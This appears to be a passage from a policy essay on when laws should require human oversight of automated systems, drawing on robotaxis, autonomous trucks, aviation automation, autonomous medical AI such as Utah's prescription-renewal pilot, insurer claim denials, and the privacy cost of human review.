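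Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to country lanes or heavy snow. The cars have also driven too few miles to compare deaths, because people in the US drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Other companies' cars may not match Waymo's results.

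These studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars supervised by a safety operator. That is their main limitation for judging a law that would put a person back in the car, because an operator might prevent some of the remaining crashes. But the operator would find it hard to stay alert. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, someone who supervised a car for 2,000 hours a year at an average of 20 mph would see one about every 37 years. Smaller problems would be more frequent, but the Tempe operator's attention failed after less than a year in the job.

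### What remote assistants control

A driverless car may still get help from a person. Waymo employs remote assistants who help when a car meets something its software can't interpret, such as a blocked lane or a police officer's hand signals. The car sends them video and a question, and they can answer it or suggest a route. The software can reject the suggestion, and it keeps control of the steering and brakes. The assistants don't watch every car continuously and can't prevent an imminent crash.

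In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over a mobile connection, which is much harder to do safely at speed. At 30 metres per second, a delay of a fifth of a second in the video and controls would add six metres to the stopping distance. The connection could also fail altogether, so a car that relies on a remote driver still needs a way to stop by itself.

Remote assistance suits problems that can wait. If a fallen tree blocks the street, the car can stop safely while someone spends half a minute finding a way around it. There must also be enough assistants to handle the requests. Google has objected that human review slows a system down, and this happened at its sister company, Waymo, during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights. The software could treat them as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent an assistant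 a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

Assistants make mistakes as well. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after an assistant wrongly told it to proceed, and an approaching moped rider fell. The software could have refused the instruction if it had given more weight to the red light. It should refuse such instructions only if it reads traffic lights more reliably than a person watching a video feed, which may be the case.

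A crash involving a driverless Cruise car is a stronger case for human judgment. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. A person on board who knew she was underneath would have kept the car still. A car that can stop itself also needs to detect when pulling over is dangerous.

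Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving fits oversight to these limits. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who doesn't have to watch the road continuously. If the vehicle can't continue within its limits, it must stop safely without waiting for help.

### Laws that would keep a person on board

In the US, the main debate over requiring a person on board concerns heavy trucks. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained safety operator in self-driving trucks. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, strongly supported the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

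California then reversed course and began allowing tests of autonomous trucks on public roads in April 2026 (Herger, 2026, *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*). Companies can now seek permits to test and deploy heavy trucks without a driver, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). On 5 August, Teamsters California (2026) sued the Department of Motor Vehicles, alleging that it had circumvented its legal duties when it made the rules. Days later, Kodiak became the first company to receive a permit to test.

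The lawsuit challenges how California made its rules, so a union victory wouldn't by itself create a permanent requirement for a driver. Such a requirement could return through the legislature. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects that the state's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, will have to weigh labour concerns against the technology industry's priorities.

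The union presents the lawsuit as a way to protect the public from dangerous trucks. It also warns that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs, as Bonk (2026) reports in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. These arguments support different laws, because requiring a person on board preserves jobs whether or not that person prevents any crashes. Legislators whose aim is safety should ask what the person can do that the truck can't.

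Companies reply that software doesn't get tired, drink or look at a phone, and that paying someone to sit in the cab removes much of the reason for automating it. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a think tank that favours free markets, calls the union's new course obstructionist. Truck companies can't assume Waymo's safety record applies to them, because its human baseline excludes motorways and its cars are a small fraction of a loaded truck's weight. A loaded truck can need about 160 metres to stop from 65 mph, so it has to detect hazards much further ahead. Martens and Zhang note that few studies of taking over control used trucks, so that research is of little help either.

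A person in the cab might be more useful after a breakdown than before a crash, because they could inspect a shifted load, put out a small fire or talk to the police. Some older rules were written for trucks with a driver aboard. US truck drivers, for example, must place warning triangles or flares on the road when they break down, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. In October 2025, federal regulators allowed the trucking company Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, so it doesn't have to pay someone to ride along on every journey to place the warnings.

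A person on board isn't necessarily an overseer, either. Aurora started driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025 but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora maintained that its software still did all the driving. An observer with no duty to intervene may reassure other road users but would fail Gaube and colleagues' test of reducing the likelihood or severity of harm.

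Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 after it failed to win enough support. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as trucks move from testing to regular use. *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, wants Congress to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the states. Such a law could limit a state's power to require a driver, depending on its wording.

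A temporary requirement for a human operator is easier to defend than a permanent one. During early testing, the software fails often enough that an alert operator is useful and stays in practice. As it improves, the operator has fewer errors to catch, pays less attention and may introduce errors by taking over unnecessarily. A regulator could require an operator until a company's trucks have driven a set distance with few interventions, and then ask for stronger evidence that the trucks can stop safely by themselves.

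### Collision avoidance in the air

Aviation has decades of experience with automatic systems whose instructions can conflict with a person's. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots of a possible collision. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at about 11,000 metres over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system told that crew to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the system's instructions, killing all 71 people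 on board.

The pilots had more time than a driver in an emergency, but they had two conflicting instructions and unclear rules about which to obey. The controller also had less information than the collision-avoidance system. He was working alone at two workstations, maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment, and he couldn't see the instructions the crews had received from their collision-avoidance systems. He also gave the Russian crew the wrong direction for the other plane.

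International rules now tell pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This matters partly because the system coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. A crew that ignores its instruction may cancel out the other crew's evasive maneuver, even if its choice would have been sensible had the other aircraft flown straight on. Responsibility for the crash also extended higher up the organization than in Tempe. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

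Fighter aircraft are a clearer case for letting a machine act without permission. In a steep turn, the forces on a pilot can drain blood from the brain and cause unconsciousness. A pilot can also become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so since 2014 many American F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

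In 2016, a student pilot passed out during an F-16 training flight over Arizona, and the aircraft dived. An instructor in another F-16 understood the danger and repeatedly told the student to recover, but had no control over the student's aircraft. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. The US Air Force credits the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

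Pilots could easily have hated this system, since fighters often fly fast and low on purpose. Its designers therefore put avoiding harm and not obstructing the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so, and the pilot can still override it. This keeps false activations rare and leaves a conscious pilot in control for nearly the whole flight.

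### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function acted on false information and the crew couldn't easily stop it. Boeing had added this software, known as MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly.

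In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time the software pushed it down again, until the aircraft hit the sea and all 189 people on board died. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew had no reason to know it existed.

The crew could have stopped it with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. Another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helping them work out what was wrong, and landed safely. This is good evidence for human override, but it also shows the danger of relying on it, since everyone on board died when a different crew had to diagnose the same fault.

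In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and start correcting such a fault within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also gave too little weight to the other alarms the faulty sensor would set off. A stick shaker was warning the Lion Air crew that the aircraft might stall, while their instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes.

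After the first crash, Boeing told pilots about the switches. In March 2019, MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crew used the switches. But this also disabled the electric controls they needed to bring the nose back up. They had to turn a wheel by hand instead, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force on the tail made the wheel too hard to move. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

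Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS activate only once for each event and limits its strength so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. These changes make it easier for pilots to override MCAS and reduce how often they need to. Better training alone would have left crews responsible for counteracting an unreliable function.

### When an override adds safety

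The effect of a human override on a vehicle's safety depends first on whether the person and the machine can each act alone or must agree. Suppose an automatic brake misses 10% of hazards, a driver misses 20%, and their failures are unrelated. If either can brake alone, the car fails to brake only when both miss the hazard, which happens 2% of the time. If the software needs the driver's agreement, the car fails to brake when either misses the hazard, which happens 28% of the time. That is worse than the 10% the automatic brake would miss with no driver at all.

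In practice, the failures are often related. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from both the driver and the software, and a driver who trusts the software may stop looking. The 2% is therefore too optimistic, but the difference between the two arrangements is still large. Emergency braking works well under the first arrangement because stopping is usually safer than continuing. Uber chose something closer to the second for the most severe emergencies, which reduced braking for false alarms but put people on the road at greater risk.

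Requiring sensors to agree makes more sense when a false activation could be deadly. If each of two independent sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000, both will do so on only one in 100 million. An aircraft pushing its nose down near the ground has no safe default comparable to stopping, so MCAS needed confirmation from a second source. Another sensor could provide it immediately, while a crew needed time to work out what was happening, so a legal requirement for human approval would have been a poor substitute.

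The power to cancel an automatic action is most useful when a person has time and has information the machine lacks. An F-16 pilot who can see the ground and intends to fly low has such information, as did the off-duty pilot who helped diagnose the fault on the Lion Air plane. The controller at Überlingen had less information than the system he contradicted. Overriding an automatic action can also endanger other people who are relying on it, as the cargo crew there was.

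A control has to work under the conditions in which people will need it. Pressing the brake in a car is simple and familiar, but the switches on the 737 MAX disabled a function the pilots needed to recover. A law that requires only a stop button or a qualified operator would not address this problem. The Parliament Magazine published a researcher's proposal that the AI Act should require randomised trials of whether human oversight works in each high-risk use. Such trials would also suit vehicles, provided they use ordinary drivers and crews, stage the failure without warning and include the other alarms that a real fault would set off.

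## Medical systems that decide without a clinician

Medical systems differ widely in how much they do alone because some patients can wait longer than others for a doctor. Cardiac arrest must be treated within minutes, but someone renewing a blood pressure prescription can usually wait a day.

| System | What it does alone | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Adjusts the insulin supply every few minutes | The wearer enters meals and can pause the pump |
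| Implanted defibrillator | Detects a deadly heart rhythm and delivers a shock | A doctor sets its thresholds in advance |
| Eye-screening software | Decides whether a patient needs a specialist | The specialist examines the patients it refers |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Is meant to renew prescriptions by itself after a trial period | Doctors review every renewal at first and a sample later |
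| AI in a Swedish mammography trial | Decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan | At least one radiologist reads every scan |

### Insulin pumps and defibrillators

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can leave a person unconscious within hours. In a closed-loop pump system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, software predicts where the level is heading, and the pump adjusts its background supply of insulin.

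Control-IQ, made by the US company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the forecast is between about 112 and 160 mg/dL, it does not change the background insulin rate. It delivers more insulin above that range and less below it, and stops delivery if the forecast falls under 70. If the forecast is above 180, it can add a correction dose, but at most once an hour and at 60% of the dose the standard formula gives. These limits matter because insulin keeps working for hours, so stopping the pump cannot undo an overdose.

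A wearer who had to approve each adjustment would face 288 decisions a day, nearly 100 of them while asleep. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared Control-IQ with ordinary pumps and sensors in 168 people. The share of time that glucose was in the healthy range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the other group.

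The wearer still has a lot of control. They enter the carbohydrates in each meal, because the pump would otherwise react too late, and they can pause delivery or turn the automation off. If the sensor sends nothing for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a preset rate.

But the wearer can correct the pump only with better information than the sensor provides. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. A false low reading can lead a person to skip insulin, just as it can make a pump withhold it. A wearer who doubts the sensor needs a finger-prick test to check it.

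An implanted defibrillator leaves even less room for a human decision. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient passes out within seconds. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% a minute. The device measures the time between heartbeats. If enough beats come faster than a limit the doctor has set, it charges, then delivers a shock if the rhythm is still dangerous.

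Implanted defibrillators sometimes treat people who don't need it, because other fast rhythms can look like the dangerous ones. *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) compared device settings in 1,500 patients. Starting treatment at a heart rate of 200 beats a minute, instead of the usual 170, cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. Doctors probably protected these patients far better by choosing good settings than they could have by trying to approve each shock.

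A wearable defibrillator, which fits like a vest, sounds an alarm before it delivers a shock, and a patient who is awake can hold down two buttons to stop it. Someone in cardiac arrest needs the shock and can't press the buttons, so the shock goes ahead. Instead of waiting for a person's approval, the device acts unless the patient objects.

### Eye screening without a specialist

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

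*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Specialist photographers took a second, more detailed set of images, which an independent centre graded without knowing the software's results. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (sensitivity, with a target of 85%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (specificity, with a target of 82.5%).

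Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. At these rates, the software refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 people who don't have the disease, but a specialist can correct those errors when examining the patients. The 13 missed patients get no further check until their next test. To find them sooner, a specialist would have to review about 829 negative results, which would use up much of the time the software saves.

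For many patients, the alternative to the software is no examination. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. When most patients never visit the specialist, software that misses 13% of cases would still find far more disease than a specialist who misses none. A law requiring a specialist to interpret every image could therefore leave more people undiagnosed.

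Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, accepts liability for its software's wrong results and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, says developers of autonomous systems should do the same. This avoids the moral crumple zone, because a family doctor who can't interpret the photographs doesn't take the blame for the software's reading. The clinic remains responsible for taking usable photographs and arranging referrals.

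The FDA has since cleared competing systems, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and in 2024 it cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. Adoption was slow at first. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening by mid-2023. The British company Skin Analytics received European certification in 2025 for software that can rule out skin cancer without a dermatologist's review.

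### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether software can also authorise treatment. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay $4 to ask an AI system from Doctronic to renew a prescription. Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but the state can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) describes how the AI renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a doctor.

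The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes ADHD medications and injectables. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of the roughly 190 permitted drugs low risk. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them.

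Under the agreement, oversight loosens in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review reports a stricter version, in which the first threshold applies separately to each class of medicine. The difference matters because 250 cases can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250 and a 29% chance in all 1,250.

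The early results were fairly good. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of them thought renewal was appropriate. The doctors also judged 31% of the AI's escalations unnecessary. According to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical licensing board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

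Later figures give more reason for caution. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that journalists obtained from the state. Of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If they had reviewed 600 renewals, those 13 would be about 2%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the problems were and how often doctors make similar mistakes when renewing prescriptions.

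Agreement between the AI and a doctor is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors judged each case on information the AI had collected. If a patient's kidneys are failing and neither the AI nor the doctor has the blood test, both may approve the wrong dose. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state has considered requiring access to patients' health records, and its presentation lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

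In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the program's immediate suspension. The board (2026) argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects, and that patients who skip this may stay on poor treatment for months or years. It also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, objects to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time and says that agreement rates alone don't prove the AI is safe.

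Utah refused to suspend its prescription-renewal pilot. Officials explained in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answered the immediate concern, but not the concern about what happens when the review ends. A stronger argument for the pilot is that many doctors already renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that nearly all of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors. It may therefore be fairer to compare the pilot with a hurried renewal, or with a patient running out of medicine, than with a careful check-up. But about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet and had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

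Responsibility is less clear than in eye screening. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. However, Nonalgorithmic reports that the company's terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a doctor-patient relationship. The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. This protects doctors from blame for decisions they didn't make, but the named doctor may not have assessed the patient.

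ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the system needs FDA oversight, and that the company wouldn't say whether it had sought the agency's permission. Utah has also allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October Utah authorised an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions, though doctors must review every case.

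### AI that decides how many radiologists read a scan

Software can also decide how much human attention each patient receives. In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard practice or to screening with AI (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*).

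In the AI group, the software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Interim results had shown that this procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported screening didn't lead to many more of these cancers, and it found that it didn't.

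These results are good evidence against requiring two radiologists for every scan, at least with this software in a similar screening program. They offer little evidence on whether to require one, because a radiologist still read every scan in the trial. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from sending the riskiest scans to two readers and how much came from the marks on the images. The marks might be less useful to inexperienced readers, since wrong AI ratings badly misled such readers in the earlier mammography experiment.

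### Laws against automated denials of care

American legislators have mostly required a clinician for a different decision, an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in effect since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own circumstances. Software can still approve claims by itself, which makes sense because a quick approval rarely harms the patient. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025.

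One of the reports behind these laws shows how easily an insurer could satisfy them on paper. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software flagged claims where the test or procedure didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches, so every refusal already had a doctor's signature. Cigna replied that the process covered only simple, low-cost claims and happened after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care.

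More evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. A Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. A lawsuit alleges that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to cut such care short. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm made coverage decisions. The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it probably overstates the overall error rate, as the social media platforms' reversal rates do. The rise in refusals is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the software caused it.

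Appeals can't fix most of these mistakes because few people appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the decisions they reconsidered. This is a good reason to require a proper review before a refusal takes effect, particularly when a patient could miss treatment while waiting.

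There is little public evidence yet that California's law has reduced wrongful refusals. To find out, the state could record how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they disagree with the software and how many refusals are overturned on appeal.

### Keeping the human backup capable

A doctor who reviews each case carefully may still become worse at the job after relying on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this risk among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors still did some examinations without the AI, so the study could compare their unaided work before and after its introduction.

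In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed them in about 60 more patients per 1,000 in the later period.

But the study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI was introduced. Since randomised trials generally find that such AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, this suggests that lost skill may not explain the whole decline. A few months of follow-up is also too short to show whether the effect grows or disappears. The finding is worrying but needs testing, particularly in trainees, who might never learn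 to work without AI.

Even so, it exposes a weakness in mandates that rely on a person to take over when the AI fails, because that person's skills may decline. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, but a doctor who was competent when appointed may not be after two years of using the system. Hospitals could check by regularly testing doctors with the AI switched off. For colonoscopy, they could begin with recorded examinations whose results they already know, so that no patient goes without the AI's help. Recordings test whether a doctor notices a polyp, but not whether they can move the instrument well enough to bring it into view.

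Mammography may need similar checks if radiologists read 44% fewer scans, since they learn partly by reading many scans. Insulin pump users also need to remember how to calculate and inject a dose when a pump breaks. They can practice briefly because the task is simple, but keeping a doctor able to do the task without the AI takes continuing work, and the hospital has to pay for it even in years when the AI never fails.

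## Privacy: what a reviewer has to see

To check whether software answered a question correctly, a reviewer has to know what the person asked. A patient expects a radiologist to look at a mammogram, but someone who asks a voice assistant about a rash usually expects that no stranger will hear the question, and they may be right if software handles it alone.

If a service handles ten million private interactions a day and samples 1% of them for human review, it shows strangers 100,000 interactions a day. If the sampling is random, someone who uses the service once a day has a 97% chance that a reviewer will see at least one of their interactions within a year. If the system gets 99% of its answers right, about 99,000 of those 100,000 interactions will contain no mistake.

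This supports Google's objection that review can reduce privacy. How much privacy people lose depends on what the system records, who sees it and what happens to it afterwards.

### Where the data goes

A system may capture more than the user meant to share. A voice assistant listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google", and if it mistakes another sound for that phrase, it records whatever people nearby are saying. Those people may include children or guests who never agreed to use it.

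Users can delete a recording that stays on their phone, but once the phone uploads it, the company controls the copies, and a reviewer may work from one that the user can't delete. For example, Google has told users of its Gemini chatbot that it keeps conversations seen by reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deletes them.

The reviewer is often a contractor's employee, sometimes in another country. More people may see the same item if a supervisor checks the reviewer's work or the user appeals. Removing the account name protects privacy only a little when the speaker mentions their own name and address.

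Review also gives a company a reason to keep data it could otherwise delete at once. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log can leave out what the person said and record only that the system acted, but a reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the action was correct.

Courts and police can demand whatever a company has stored. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. It later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A duty to keep conversations for review would create the same kind of archive, although no oversight law caused this one.

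### Voice assistants and smart glasses

In 2019, journalists revealed that people working for Amazon, Google and Apple were listening to recordings from voice assistants. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings and judged that 153 had started without the activation phrase. The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors had heard medical conversations and couples having sex. Google said its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of recordings. At that rate, someone who used the assistant once a day would have about a 50% chance of being heard within a year.

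The companies used this review mainly to train their software to understand speech better. Reviewers also helped fix a privacy fault by identifying accidental recordings, but they had to listen to the recordings to do so. After the reports, Apple suspended its program and later restarted it with its own employees, using recordings only from people who had opted in. Google paused its reviews in the EU.

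The lawsuits took much longer. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in December 2024, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and its settlement still needed a judge's approval. PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for 68 million voice assistant privacy settlement* (2026) reports that the settlement covers buyers of Google devices as well as people whose conversations the assistant recorded by accident or disclosed to outside review companies. The plaintiffs also complained about targeted advertising, so the $68 million doesn't reflect harm from human review alone.

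Smart glasses raise the same problem with video. In late February 2026, Swedish journalists reported that employees of a Meta subcontractor in Kenya had viewed footage from customers' glasses. *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (Nag, 2026) describes workers seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex. The workers were reviewing the clips to develop AI tools, so this too was product training.

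US lawsuits followed. On 31 August, lawyers expanded one to cover bystanders who had never owned the glasses, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). The suit alleges that Meta passed footage to Sama, a company based in Nairobi. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports further claims in September from users who say paid reviewers abroad saw intimate footage of them. These are allegations, and it isn't yet known what Meta will have to pay or change.

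The companies chose to carry out these reviews without a human-oversight mandate requiring them, so the cases are weak evidence against mandates. They do show what can happen when a company sends private material to a large contract workforce. They also suggest that a company could abuse a mandate by citing its oversight duty to justify collecting footage it mainly wants for training.

### Scanning private messages in the EU

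EU law requires companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse to ensure human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Since 2021, an exception to the rules on confidential communications has let companies do this scanning voluntarily. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo reported scanning under the exception in 2023 and 2024. Their human review is mainly for safety, although Google also uses it to tune its detection tools.

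The companies use two main methods. Hash matching turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. AI classifiers look for new abuse images, or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Classifiers are more likely to be wrong than hash matching because this material has not been identified before.

Small error rates matter when a company scans billions of items. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A tool that wrongly flagged one innocent item in 100,000 would have produced 96,000 false alarms. The Commission mentions rates as low as one in 50 billion for some tools. At that rate, Microsoft would have expected no false alarms.

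Human review removes some false alarms before they lead to a report. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged (0.5%). Yubo's moderators took no action in 13% of the cases that its software flagged as grooming, down from 20% in 2023. Without this review, Yubo might have reported many innocent users to the authorities.

But moderators have to read a conversation to decide that it is innocent. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that moderators have viewed the private messages of thousands of innocent users. Yubo identified 7,720 cases in 2023 and 4,484 in 2024. If those were the confirmed cases, its error rates imply about 1,900 false alarms in 2023 and 700 in 2024, so "thousands" is plausible for Yubo alone.

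Breyer also cites the German police and a former EU commissioner for error rates of 50% to 75%. These figures probably measure something different, such as the share of reports that do not involve a crime under national law. A moderator and a police officer can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same photograph.

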